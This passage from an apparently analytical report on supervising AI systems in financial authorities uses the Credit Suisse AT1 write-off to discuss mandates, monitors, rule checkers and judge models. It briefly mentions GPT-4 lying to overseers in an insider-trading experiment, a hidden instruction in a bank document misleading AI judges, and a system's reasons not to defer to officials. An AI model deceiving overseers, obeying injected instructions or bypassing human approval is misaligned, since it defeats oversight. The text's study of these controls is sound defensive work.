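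One of the new tools, a federal guarantee for central-bank loans to a bank that has run out of adequate collateral, was less improvised than it looked. The association of Swiss private banks, ABPS (2024), points out that the government had started working in March 2022 to put this guarantee into ordinary law. Officials therefore knew a year ahead that they wanted it, and used emergency law because the legislation was not ready.

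The treatment of Credit Suisse's additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds is harder to explain in this way. Regulators count such bonds as capital because the bank can write them off if a "viability event" defined in the contract occurs. Credit Suisse had about 16.5 billion francs of them. On 19 March the Federal Council added Article 5a to the ordinance, authorising FINMA to order a write-off, and FINMA did so the same day. The bondholders lost everything, while shareholders, who normally bear losses first, received compensation in the takeover.

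About 3,000 investors appealed. On 1 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order in one of the cases. Its press release, the Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), sets out the reasoning:

1. No viability event had occurred. The bank met its capital requirements, and the state's support provided liquidity, not capital.
2. The write-off seriously interfered with property rights and so needed a clear basis in law. The existing articles on which FINMA relied were too vague or dealt with other matters.
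3. Article 5a did not supply that basis, because it was unconstitutional in several respects.

The legal commentary *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (cdbf.ch, 2025) reports that Credit Suisse itself had written in an email at 4.24 pm on 19 March that the bond terms did not allow a write-off. It also reports the court's holding that the Federal Council had to decide whether the conditions for emergency action existed and could not leave that decision to FINMA.

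The commentary then criticises the ruling. Capital and liquidity are hard to separate when customers are fleeing, and in the authorities' view Credit Suisse could not have survived the weekend without a large capital injection. Temporary nationalisation, the realistic alternative to the takeover, would have required a write-off too. The Federal Council had also made the political decision to intervene, and left FINMA to do its normal job of applying the rule to the bank.

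FINMA and UBS appealed the ruling to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended the ruling's effect, so the bonds remain worthless for now, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. The lower court has not yet decided whether anyone must restore them. The appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

The Supreme Court has dismissed the shareholder's claim against the state. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) reports that the court, in its written reasons, treated the conditions for emergency law in March 2023 as met. That may help FINMA, because the lower court had doubted that they were. But the shareholder's case was not about the bonds, so the ruling does not settle whether Article 5a was precise enough or whether the Federal Council could leave the decision to FINMA.

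### What a monitor would have reported

Suppose FINMA had been using a supervisory system that weekend and the system had recommended writing off the bonds. The monitor's report would have depended on which version of the mandate the monitor was using.

| Mandate | Likely report on the write-off |
|---|---|
| Ordinary law on 15 March | Departure: no capital shortfall and no clear power |
| With the ordinance of 16 March | Departure: the new powers concern liquidity |
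| With Article 5a, added on 19 March | Within FINMA's powers |
| After the 2025 ruling, if it becomes final | Departure: Article 5a was invalid |

The first two reports are likely but not certain, because FINMA argued in court that the bond contract and ordinary law were enough even without Article 5a. A monitor using this interpretation would have reported no departure before the ruling.

A monitor with the amended mandate could have confirmed that FINMA had the power to write off the bonds, but not that it should have done so. The court faulted Article 5a for not defining precisely enough when a write-off must take place. The monitor would also have had no grounds to object if the system had recommended against a write-off.

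The Swiss authorities' general aim hardly changed that week. They wanted a stable financial system on both 15 and 19 March, but they changed a constraint, the protection of one group of creditors. The finance department later wrote in *FAQ Credit Suisse* (EFD, 2024) that the takeover had strengthened confidence, prevented serious harm to the economy and cost the state and taxpayers as little as possible. That answer does not mention the bondholders, so a monitor that used it as the objective would have counted their 16.5 billion franc loss as a saving.

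### An exception written in advance

American law already had a procedure for a similar problem. When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally choose the solution that costs its insurance fund least, which can mean losses for depositors with more than the insured $250,000. The *systemic risk exception* lifts this requirement if following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception, and the Treasury Secretary must approve it after consulting the President. They used it on 12 March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, to protect all depositors there and at Signature Bank, which had also failed.

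A monitor given the American statute would have reported that the authorities departed from the least-cost rule in a way the statute allows. It could have checked the two votes and the Secretary's approval, but not whether the harm the authorities feared was serious enough, because the statute gives no figure. The goal was therefore partly open, but the statute set out who could settle it and how.

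According to trend's *UBS Fortschritte beim Abwicklungsplan 2025*, the Swiss regulator FINMA supports a government plan to write more crisis options into law, including an ordered sale of an entire bank, so that the authorities can avoid emergency law in the next crisis.

### The Bank of England bot

VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker* describes a thought experiment about "BoB", the Bank of England Bot. BoB starts by gathering information and making forecasts. It works more cheaply than people and performs very well on 999 days out of 1,000, so the bank gives it more to do and spends less on other precautions. Then, in a crisis, BoB does something no human would, comparable to a navy sinking its own slowest ships. Officials would like to switch it off, but by then other critical systems may depend on it.

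The column attributes the danger to fixed objectives: "Humans can adjust their objectives. BoB cannot." This contrast is weaker now that officials can give a language model a new instruction in a minute. But they still have to know what to write, and the instruction may not override behaviour the model learned in training. According to the column, BoB would be invaluable in a crisis for gathering and analysing information while people make the decisions.

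In their later paper, Danielsson and Uthemann call a related danger *wrong-way risk*, a term for exposure that grows just as the risk becomes severe. Danielsson summarized it on a slide in his 2025 talk: "When AI is needed the most, it knows the least". The authority comes to trust AI on routine decisions, where it has plenty of examples and mistakes do little harm, and then uses it for decisions where past data are little help.

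This argument is based on how such systems learn, and the paper does not measure how they perform in crises. Danielsson and Uthemann also cite studies suggesting that AI can be better at predicting crises, although they doubt that this would hold for an unprecedented one. An authority should expect its system to do worse in a crisis than on an ordinary day. But officials also do worse in a crisis, and the paper does not compare their performance with that of AI in the same crisis.

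### Making stability measurable

If "financial stability" is too vague, an authority could try to replace it with a number, such as *growth-at-risk*. This is an estimate of how the economy would do in a bad case, often the growth rate it has only a 5% chance of falling below. In *Vulnerable Growth* (2019), Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone found that in the United States this bad case became much worse when financial conditions deteriorated, while the best case changed little.

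Suppose forecasters expect growth of 2% next year and see a 5% chance that it will be below −3%. The authority tells its AI system to keep the chance of growth below −2% under 5%. The system recommends tighter limits on mortgage lending, which would lower expected growth to 1.8% but leave a 5% chance of growth below −1.9%. A monitor can rerun the forecast and confirm that the recommendation meets the target.

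The European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system as a whole, has worked on a broader measure called the macroprudential stance. It compares the risks in the system with its resilience and the policies already in place. Policy is too loose if more risk remains than the authority wants to accept. One way to estimate the remaining risk is to measure the gap between expected growth and growth-at-risk. In the example, this gap is five percentage points before the new limits and 3.7 points after them.

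Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much ordinary growth to give up to make bad outcomes less severe. These decisions amount to setting the weights discussed in earlier sections. The number is also nearly useless when a bank may not open the next day. And two rescues that protected the economy equally well would get the same score, even if one wiped out bondholders and the other made taxpayers pay. That choice is still in dispute in Swiss courts.

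### Facilities with triggers fixed in advance

Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks commit in advance to provide liquidity automatically when a specified event occurs, such as prices falling by a set amount. They worry that private firms' AI will make runs too fast for people to stop. In an article for the LSE's Systemic Risk Centre (2025), they warn that liquidity facilities that depend on human decisions, or even committee meetings, are likely to be too slow.

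Their model shows why speed matters. Investors choose whether to run or stay, and a crisis occurs if the share who get out reaches the system's resilience, *r*. Running pays nothing, while staying costs *c* but pays *b* if there is no crisis. An investor on the borderline between running and staying considers every possible share of runners equally likely, so for her the chance of avoiding a crisis is *r*. She is indifferent when *br* = *c*, so a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below *c*/*b*.

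Now suppose that AI investors always get out in time, while humans who try to run succeed only with probability *p*. If AI makes up a share μ of the market, the critical level of resilience is

r* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

With *c*/*b* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.6, the critical level is 0.3 in a market without AI and 0.4 in one where half the investors are AI. A financial system with resilience of 0.35 would survive in the first market but suffer a run in the second.

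A trigger is meant to change what investors expect. If they know that the central bank will step in once prices fall 10%, they have no reason to coordinate on a strategy that pays only if prices fall 30%. Danielsson and Uthemann make this argument in words but do not include the facility in their model, so the model supports their worry about speed better than it supports the remedy.

If the rule were that a facility lends only once prices have fallen by 10%, the monitor's job would be easy. It could check whether prices fell that far, whether the facility opened in time, and whether the facility lent the right amount on the right terms. A loan after a fall of 9% would clearly break the rule.

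But the trigger doesn't show whether prices fell because of a panic or because the assets were worth less than people had thought. The authority also has to decide when the facility closes and who may override it. Danielsson warns that banks could game a badly designed trigger. For example, a fund that wanted the central bank's support could sell assets to turn a 9% fall into a 10% fall.

The contract for Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds defined in advance the viability event that would trigger losses for bondholders. According to the lower court, that event had not happened when the authorities wanted the bonds to absorb losses. A precise trigger helps a monitor notice that someone has overridden it, but doesn't stop a government from overriding it.

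### Systems that are unsure of the objective

Another approach is to build a system that treats its objective as uncertain. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine both work towards what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it from what she does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell set out this approach in 2016 and used it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) to study whether a machine would let people switch it off.

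Suppose an AI system is considering freezing a bank's payments. It estimates a 70% chance that the freeze is worth 10 to the officials in charge and a 30% chance that it does harm worth 15. If the system acts alone, the average value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. If it asks first, and the officials know what they want, they will approve a good freeze and refuse a harmful one, which raises the average value to 0.7 × 10 = 7. A system designed to pursue the officials' objectives therefore has good reason to ask them.

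The system has less reason to ask officials who make mistakes. If they choose wrongly 20% of the time, asking is worth 4.7. If they choose wrongly more than about 39% of the time, the system does better by acting alone. Delay also weakens the reason to ask. If waiting for an answer reduces the value of asking by more than 4.5, the system would not ask even perfect officials. In a bank run, waiting is harmful and officials are unusually unsure of themselves, so the system has the least reason to defer when an authority would most want it to. An authority should therefore make approval a constraint for drastic steps rather than let the system calculate whether to ask.

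A monitor could then check whether the system asked before each such step and accepted a refusal. But the authority would still have to specify whom the system must obey. FINMA, the Federal Council and the Federal Administrative Court did not all want the same thing for the AT1 bonds, and a system would have learned a different objective from each. The theory also assumes that the person knows what she wants, but Danielsson and Uthemann argue that in a severe crisis she may not know yet.

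### Authorising, dating and passing on a change

Whichever approach an authority takes, somebody may need to change the system's objective or constraints during a crisis. The authority can write the procedure for making such a change in advance, even though it can't specify the change itself.

The procedure should first ensure that whoever changes the specification has the legal power to do so. The developers who can edit the instructions usually lack that power. If the Swiss ruling stands, even FINMA could not decide in the Federal Council's place that emergency conditions exist, and a system run by FINMA would have an even weaker claim to do so. The system should accept a new mandate only as a signed text from named officials, and should not infer one from a minister's press conference.

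Approval also has to come before any irreversible step. In 2023 a six-member parliamentary delegation approved the emergency loans and guarantees for Credit Suisse. Parliament later rejected them, but the state had already committed the money by contract, so the vote had no effect. AWP's *Bundesrat will parlamentarisches Veto bei Notkrediten verhindern* reports that a committee of the lower house now wants a rejection like this to force the government to reclaim the money. The government replies that a guarantee parliament could cancel later would be practically worthless. Both arguments have merit, and an authority could apply them to software. A change that only lets a system recommend something new can take effect before it is confirmed, but one that lets the system commit money needs full approval first.

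Quicker court review would also help. In plädoyer's *Es ist umstritten, ob Notrecht zulässig war* (2023), the constitutional lawyer Andreas Stöckli suggests that people affected by emergency law should have access to an urgent procedure at the Federal Supreme Court. A monitor could then learn whether an amendment was valid while that still mattered.

Each version of the specification needs a start time, an expiry date and a stated reason. For Credit Suisse, the date alone would not be enough, because Article 5a and FINMA's order both date from 19 March. In a report on emergency law, Switzerland's Federal Council said it would look into keeping a systematic record of emergency ordinances and would justify them against a set list of criteria. Karin Frick, who summarises the report, notes that emergency law shifts power from parliament to the government, which therefore has a greater duty to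 give reasons. An authority that changes its AI system's mandate in a hurry should keep a similar record.

The monitor should also keep old versions of the mandate. It would check each action against the version in force when the action was taken, and list separately the actions that only an emergency change had made permissible. Its entry for the AT1 bonds could record that there was no clear power to act before the amendment, that the action was permitted after it, and that the amendment is being challenged in court.

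A mandate can change even when its text stays the same. Swiss banking law lets the government restrict bonuses "for the duration" of state support. In March 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this only allowed the government to postpone bonuses at Credit Suisse. In a judgment published in October 2026, the Federal Supreme Court decided that the phrase limits when the government may act, not how long the measure lasts, so the government could cancel them. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses* reports that the lower court's decision could have affected about 1,000 former employees. A system that followed the lower court's reading would have reported the cancelled bonuses as departures from the mandate for a year and a half, and would then have needed an update.

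The authority then has to confirm that the system applies the change, using some test cases that should get a new answer and some that should not. After Article 5a, for example, the system should give a new answer about AT1 bonds but not about a bank's ordinary bonds. The authority can test a language model within minutes of giving it the new text. A model trained on past decisions may need new examples that do not exist yet, and until it has them, the authority should let it supply information but not recommendations. When the emergency powers expire, the authority should run the same cases again to confirm that the system has stopped applying those powers.

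## Checking single actions against written rules

With a dated specification, a monitor can check a single action, such as a letter to a bank, against the rules in force at the time. The authority first needs a record of the action detailed enough to check.

### What the record must contain

Suppose a supervisory system drafts and sends letters telling banks to correct weaknesses. It sends Northbank a letter demanding a plan to raise capital within 30 days, and Northbank complains. The monitor needs six things from the record, each of which is necessary for at least one check.

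| What to store | What the monitor cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| Version of the specification | Whether a rule added in May applied to this letter |
| Inputs | Whether a wrong capital figure came from Northbank's return or from the system |
| Tools called | Whether the system opened files it had no right to use |
| Output, word for word | Whether Northbank received the text that the official had read |
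| Approving official | Whether that person had the power to approve it |
| Time of each step | Whether approval came before the letter went out |

The authority can't fill these gaps later by rerunning the system, because a language model may write a different letter from the same inputs. The authority should also record which version of the model it used, since a supplier can replace the model without changing its name.

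The record should come from the software that carries out the system's requests to open files or send messages, not from the model's own account of what it did. In the insider-trading experiment described earlier, GPT-4 lied to its overseers about its reasons for a trade. To expose later tampering, each entry can include a *hash* of the previous entry, a short code computed from its text. Changing even a comma produces a completely different hash, so someone who rewrote an old entry would have to recompute every later hash. If the authority regularly deposits the latest hash with an outside auditor, even recomputing the hashes would not hide the change, because the latest one would no longer match the auditor's copy.

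The record should also include decisions not to act. A system that reads returns from 500 banks and flags 50 has decided not to flag the other 450. Those banks receive no letter, and some of them may be cases the system missed.

How long the authority must keep all this depends on how long mistakes take to come to light. A US government memorandum of May 2026 requires federal agencies to keep security logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, according to FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage*. Those periods suit investigating cyberattacks but would be too short for a system that predicts bank failures two years ahead. Court cases can also take longer than a year. The first court ruling on Credit Suisse's bonds came two and a half years after the write-off.

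On 4 November 2026 the OCC, which regulates American national banks, issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the current US administration's name for AI. A footnote discloses that the OCC prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. This is more than many public bodies disclose, but it is a small example of an incomplete record. The footnote doesn't name the model, the person or the date, so an outsider could not check the approval. The OCC may well hold those details internally.

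### Turning a rule into a checking program

*Runtime verification* checks a system's behaviour while it runs. It compares the stream of events the system produces with a rule written in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order of events. It does not prove that the system will always behave well, which nobody knows how to do for a large language model.

Consider the rule that no letter goes to a bank unless an official has approved that exact text. In symbols:

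G [ sent(x) → O ∃o (official(o) ∧ approved(o, x)) ]

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "only if", and O means "at this moment or some earlier one". The symbol ∃o means "there is some person o", and ∧ means "and". The whole formula means that at every moment, the system sends a text x only if an official has approved x by that moment.

A program can apply this formula in four steps:

1. Start with an empty list of approved texts.
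2. When someone approves a text, check that the person is on the register of officials, and if so add the text to the list.
3. When the system sends a letter, look for its text on the list.
4. If the text is missing, report a breach.

Engineers call such a program a monitor, but "checker" avoids confusion with the person or body that reads its reports. The example below shows what the checker would do with one morning's log.

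| Time | Event | Approved texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | An official approves text A | A | No breach |
| 10:05 | The system sends A to Eastbank | A | No breach |
| 10:20 | An official approves text B, which gives Northbank 60 days | A, B | No breach |
| 10:21 | The system shortens the deadline to 30 days, which makes text C | A, B | No breach |
| 10:22 | The system sends C to Northbank | A, B | Breach |
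| 10:40 | An official approves C | A, B, C | The breach at 10:22 stands |

If the record had contained only a tick next to "Northbank letter approved", the checker would have passed the letter at 10:22. If the record had contained no times, the approval at 10:40 would have seemed to cover that letter.

The formula also omits the recipient, so the system could send text A to Westbank as well without breaking the rule. An official who approved a letter to one bank would presumably object. Writing approved(o, b, x) and sent(b, x), where b is the bank, closes this gap. Writing a rule in symbols does not prevent such omissions, but it makes them easier to find, because a colleague can invent a log that the formula allows but the official would not.

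The checker can also prevent a breach instead of reporting it. If the authority places it between the system and the mail server, it blocks the 10:22 letter. This works because the rule concerns only past events, and information about those is already available to the checker when it has to decide.

Rules that require a future action are harder to check. If a rule says an examiner must eventually review every bank the system flags, no log of finite length can prove a breach, because the examiner might still review the bank tomorrow. If the rule sets a deadline of 30 days, the checker can report a breach on day 31. It can't stop the breach, since a program cannot make an examiner do a review, but it could send a reminder on day 25.

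Now compare the instruction to act proportionately, which roughly means that a measure should be suitable for its aim, no harsher than necessary, and not out of proportion to the benefit. The formula is short:

G [ action(x) → proportionate(x) ]

A formula containing proportionate(x) is of no use, because no program can work out from the log whether proportionate(x) is true. Temporal logic handles words such as "always" and "before", but someone still has to supply a test for every other term.

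An authority can code parts of the principle. For example, it might forbid the system from proposing a fine unless the bank has already had a warning. That rule has the same form as the rule about approved letters, and a checker could enforce it just as well. But a system could satisfy the rule by sending a warning one minute before each proposed fine, so the authority would again have replaced an objective with a measure.

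### Rules of this kind for AI agents

*AgentSpec* (2025), by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, introduces a small language for writing rules to check an AI agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the letter rule, the trigger would be the agent's request to use the mail server, the condition would be that the text is not on the approved list, and the response would be to stop the agent or call an official.

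In tests by Wang and colleagues, their rules prevented more than 90% of the unsafe runs by agents that write and run code, and all the hazardous actions by household robots. With the rules in place, self-driving cars complied with the tested traffic laws in every case. Checking took milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model may need to write a letter.

These results show that enforcement works when someone has written a suitable rule, but writing the rules may be harder. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write them, 96% of the alarms from the robot rules were justified, but those rules caught only 71% of the hazards. The model's other rules identified 87% of the risky code and kept the cars within the law in five of eight scenarios. A newer model would probably do better. Even so, an authority that let a model write its rules would need to check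 most carefully for missing rules, because actions that no rule covers raise no alarm.

*ShieldAgent* (2025), by Zhaorun Chen, Mintong Kang and Bo Li, starts from written policy documents, which is closer to a financial authority's situation. It extracts rules that a program can verify, groups them, and retrieves the relevant ones when an agent is about to act. In its tests, it found about 90% of the violations, with 65% fewer language model queries and 58% less time than earlier methods. Neither project tested an agent that supervises banks.

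### A second model as judge

For rules that need interpretation, an authority can give the rule and the record of an action to a second language model, which acts as a judge and decides whether the action complied. The judge can decide whether proportionate(x) is true, which the formula for proportionality could not do. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework mentions such judges among the ways for a bank to test its controls. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that a June 2026 draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, also pointed banks towards AI that monitors other AI. Judges are attractive because they can read every letter, while examiners may have time for one in 50.

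The best-known study of this approach for written specifications is *SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed Ahmed, Kevin Klyman and colleagues. They split the behavioural guidelines that AI companies publish into more than 100 statements and generated prompts to test each one. They then collected answers from 16 models made by six developers and used models to judge whether the answers complied. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

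Ahmed and colleagues' central test compares a company's specification, its model's answers and its model's verdicts on those answers. Suppose an authority's drafting model writes a letter and a judge model from the same supplier faults it. The letter may break the rule, the judge may have misread it, or the rule may be unclear, and each of these problems needs attention. If the judge passes the letter, the authority learns much less, because both models may have made the same mistake. Ahmed and colleagues therefore treat consistency among the three as a minimum standard.

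An authority needs to know how far it can trust a judge's verdicts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But they were comparing preferences between two chatbot answers, which are easier to judge than whether a letter to a bank breaks a legal standard. In the disagreement tests described earlier, agreement among three judges applying the same written specification was only moderate.

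Agreement rates can also mislead when breaches are rare. Suppose experienced examiners read 1,000 letters and find 20 disproportionate. A judge that catches 18 of the 20 but also faults 10% of the sound letters will raise 116 alarms, of which 98 are false. It agrees with the examiners on 90% of the letters, while a judge that passed every letter would agree on 98% and catch no breaches. An authority should therefore report separately how many breaches its judge catches and how many sound letters it faults. It also needs enough known breaches to measure the catch rate reliably, because with only 20, each additional miss lowers the rate by five percentage points.

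Asking the judge narrower questions than whether a letter is proportionate would probably help. The authority could ask whether the letter cites a specific finding, whether it explains why a milder step would not be enough, and whether its deadline falls within the range in the policy manual. An ordinary program can check the deadline. The examiners can then see which question caused a disagreement, although three correct answers do not prove that a letter is proportionate.

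### Why the judge should come from another supplier

A judge from the same company as the supervisory system may have been trained on much the same data and in the same way to interpret instructions. If the authority means working days when it writes "30 days" in its rules, but the system counts calendar days, the judge may well do the same and pass every letter with the wrong deadline.

Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues measured this tendency across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to share more errors.

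Suppose an authority's system misreads a rule in 100 letters out of 1,000. A judge that overlooks 10% of such errors would let ten bad letters through, while one that shares 60% of the misreadings would let 60 through. The authority might see few alarms and conclude that the system was doing well.

Judges may also favour their own work. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models scored their own texts higher than others that human readers considered equally good.

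Changing supplier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues found that the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Since an authority would choose good models for both jobs, its examiners should read a random sample of the letters the judge passed, not just the ones it faulted.

A bank's documents could also mislead both models. If a board paper contains a hidden instruction to treat the bank as sound, a judge that reads the whole file may follow it, as the supervisory system did. A judge that sees only the letter and the rule is safer from this attack, but it can't check the letter's facts. The authority could use one judge of each kind and investigate when they disagree.

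### What international and American bodies ask of banks

Financial authorities have published more about how banks should control AI than about how authorities control their own AI. The FSB released its final guidance on 15 October 2026. The guidance has no legal force. The consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), states that the FSB's decisions are not binding on anyone. In July the FSB described the 12 practices as a reference for firms' boards and senior managers, not an international standard.

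The final text calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The June draft gave financial transactions above a certain threshold as an example, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The Greek outlet Infocom reports that the intensity of oversight in the final version also depends on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

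The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms could treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". According to CNA, it now warns that agents do not reason like humans and "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". The correction matters because a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may assume that it will notice an absurd instruction, as the worker carrying boxes noticed the vase.

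According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final report adds that new tools or prompts can change an agent's actions and capabilities. The version number in the record therefore has to cover the tools and prompts as well as the rules.

The OCC's framework is for examiners who assess banks and creates no new requirements. Its first component covers a system's defined purpose and permitted use. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may use, what actions it could take, and when a human must review or suspend it. The bank would do this before deploying the system and again after any material change. Most of these items would serve as constraints in a specification,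 and a checker could enforce several directly.

Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring under the framework covers both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The framework also includes "Documentation & Auditability" among the components that provide evidence that controls still work. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) advises banks to consider whether they could reconstruct an erroneous action and identify the customers it affected. Doing both would require most of the six items in the record.

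Steptoe also notes that the examiners needed something new because the American banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk when they revised it in April 2026. A conventional credit model gives the same output for the same inputs, so a bank can validate it and wait a while before checking it again. A language model's outputs vary, and its supplier may update it soon after the bank validates it, so the bank has good reason to check its actions as they happen.

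### What carries over to an authority

The OCC says AI can make bank supervision more efficient, but the framework covers banks' systems, not the OCC's own. Much of it would still be useful to an authority, because a written purpose, a list of permitted tools and a log serve the same function there as in a bank. The OCC's principle that controls should depend on what a failure could do, not on how sophisticated the technology is, also applies. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Similarly, an authority may need more control over a basic program that emails banks automatically than over an advanced model that summarises filings for examiners.

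Approval triggers based on monetary value are poorly suited to financial authorities. A bank can require approval for every payment above £1 million because the amount roughly indicates the possible loss, though it has to add payments together or the agent could avoid approval by making two payments of £600,000. An authority's letter to a bank costs almost nothing to send, but news of it could start a run on that bank. An authority would do better to require approval whenever the system is about to send something outside the organisation, exercise a legal power or disclose confidential information.

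The trigger also can't be too broad. Imagine that the system takes 2,000 steps a week, of which 60 are letters, and that an official needs 20 minutes to review a letter properly. Approving the letters takes 20 hours. If the authority required approval for every step and gave the official the same 20 hours, she would have 36 seconds for each. Greenberg Traurig reports that the OCC warns of this, since high volumes of approvals may undermine oversight. (How well people review an AI system's work is a larger subject.)

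The greatest difference between a bank's payment agent and a system that looks for weak banks is that the system's worst error is often to do nothing. Approval triggers respond to things an agent is about to do, which are the main danger with a payment agent. When the system wrongly passes over a bank, it produces no letter, payment or request for approval. The authority could treat each decision not to flag a bank as an event, but if officials had to approve all 450, they would in effect be doing the supervision by hand. It could instead have an official review a random sample of these decisions, along with all those that involve large banks.

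The FSB's warning about unexpected interpretations applies to authorities at least as strongly as to banks, because an agent can misunderstand the goal of promoting the soundness of banks in many more ways than the goal of paying an invoice. An approval trigger will catch a misreading only if it leads to a step that needs approval and the official notices what is wrong.

### When every step is permitted

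National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* notes that an AI system may run normally in a technical sense while taking inappropriate or harmful actions. The remedies it mentions, such as limits on an agent's permissions or on how fast it may act, help when an action is visibly out of bounds. But the authority can still fail in its duty even if every action is within bounds.

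This can happen when several agents share the work. Ramasamy's *Response to Consultation*, a comment on the FSB's draft, recommends adding the risk that arises when one agent hands work to another. Suppose an agent reads Northbank's board papers and reports that the bank will be short of capital if the sale of a subsidiary falls through. A second agent shortens this to "Northbank expects to be short of capital", and a third drafts a letter demanding a plan. The first agent reported accurately, the second kept within its word limit, and the third relied on the summary as instructed. If the rules cover only each agent's task, the checker finds no breach, although the letter rests on a false statement.

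Other duties can be checked only by comparing actions. For example, an authority should treat similar banks alike. If its policy allows deadlines of 30 to 90 days, a letter giving Northbank 30 days and a letter giving a nearly identical bank 90 days both comply with the policy, even though the banks are treated differently. A program could compare the two letters, but someone would first have to define which banks count as similar.

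Suppose the system may recommend 50 inspections a quarter, an official must approve each one, and no bank may be inspected more than once a year. The system ranks banks by their chance of failure, which usually puts small banks first. After a year, officials have approved 200 inspections, each at a bank with real weaknesses, but none at the ten banks that hold most of the country's deposits. The checker has reported no breaches. If the authority's main statutory duty is to protect the financial system, as the PRA's is, it has neglected the banks most important to that duty.

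A rule requiring yearly inspections of each of the ten largest banks is easy to write and check once somebody notices this pattern. But the officials approved the recommendations one at a time, and nothing was wrong with any of them. The pattern appears only when someone looks at the year's 200 inspections together.

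## Testing behaviour over many cases

The neglect of the largest banks in that example took a year to show. An authority can look for such patterns before it uses a system by testing it on invented cases. Once the system is in use, the authority can sample its real actions and track what happens to the banks.

### Benchmark tasks and tabletop exercises

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest testing an authority's AI on benchmark tasks and in tabletop exercises, particularly ones based on the authority's own activities. A benchmark task is a fixed problem with a known answer. For the system that flags weak banks, it could be 300 bank files that experienced examiners have sorted by whether the bank needs an inspection. The authority would count missed cases and false alarms separately, and repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model.

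Files on real failed banks provide test cases with known outcomes, but a language model's training data may include those outcomes. Given Silicon Valley Bank's figures for 2022, a model may flag the bank because it was trained on reports of the collapse. Removing the name won't help much when the figures are public. The authority can change the figures, but its examiners then have to judge an invented bank and may disagree.

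Danielsson and Uthemann also borrow two checks from AI safety research, which test whether standard inputs give reasonable outputs and whether similar inputs give similar outputs. They propose these for private firms' AI, but an authority can also run them on its own AI. For example, it could raise a bank's reported bad loans from 3.1% to 3.2% of lending and compare the AI's estimates of the bank's chance of failure. A jump from 4% to 30% would need an explanation. Whether the AI flags the bank is a poor guide on its own, because any system with a threshold will flag some banks and not others that are nearly identical.

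In a tabletop exercise, officials act out an emergency while an organiser reveals new information in stages. Danielsson and Uthemann would have the AI rule on macroprudential actions and suggest responses to hypothetical crises. For example, Northbank might lose 5% of its deposits in the first hour, a minister might hint at a guarantee on television in the second, and the authority might send the system a signed change to its mandate in the third. The monitor can check whether the system waited for the signed text and whether it asked an official before taking any irreversible step. There is no known correct answer to compare the advice with, so the exercise tests the system's conduct but is weak evidence of whether its advice would have stopped the run.

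A realistic exercise also needs banks that react. The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario of 2024 let participants change their strategies as the simulation developed, according to Danielsson and Uthemann's article for the Systemic Risk Centre. They suggest adding direct links between the authority's AI and private firms' AI so that the authority could test how the firms respond. The authority could also use these links to test its own AI, for example to check whether the AI's advice would lead ten banks to sell the same bonds. The results would depend on how realistically the banks behave in the simulation, and they might act differently with real money at stake.

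### Pairs that differ in one feature

An authority often doesn't know the right answer for an invented bank, but it may know that two banks should get the same answer. In a paired test, it gives the system two files that differ in only one feature.

Economists have long used this method on people. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés that carried randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50% more calls from employers than those with Black-sounding names, and the researchers could measure this gap without deciding which applicants deserved a call.

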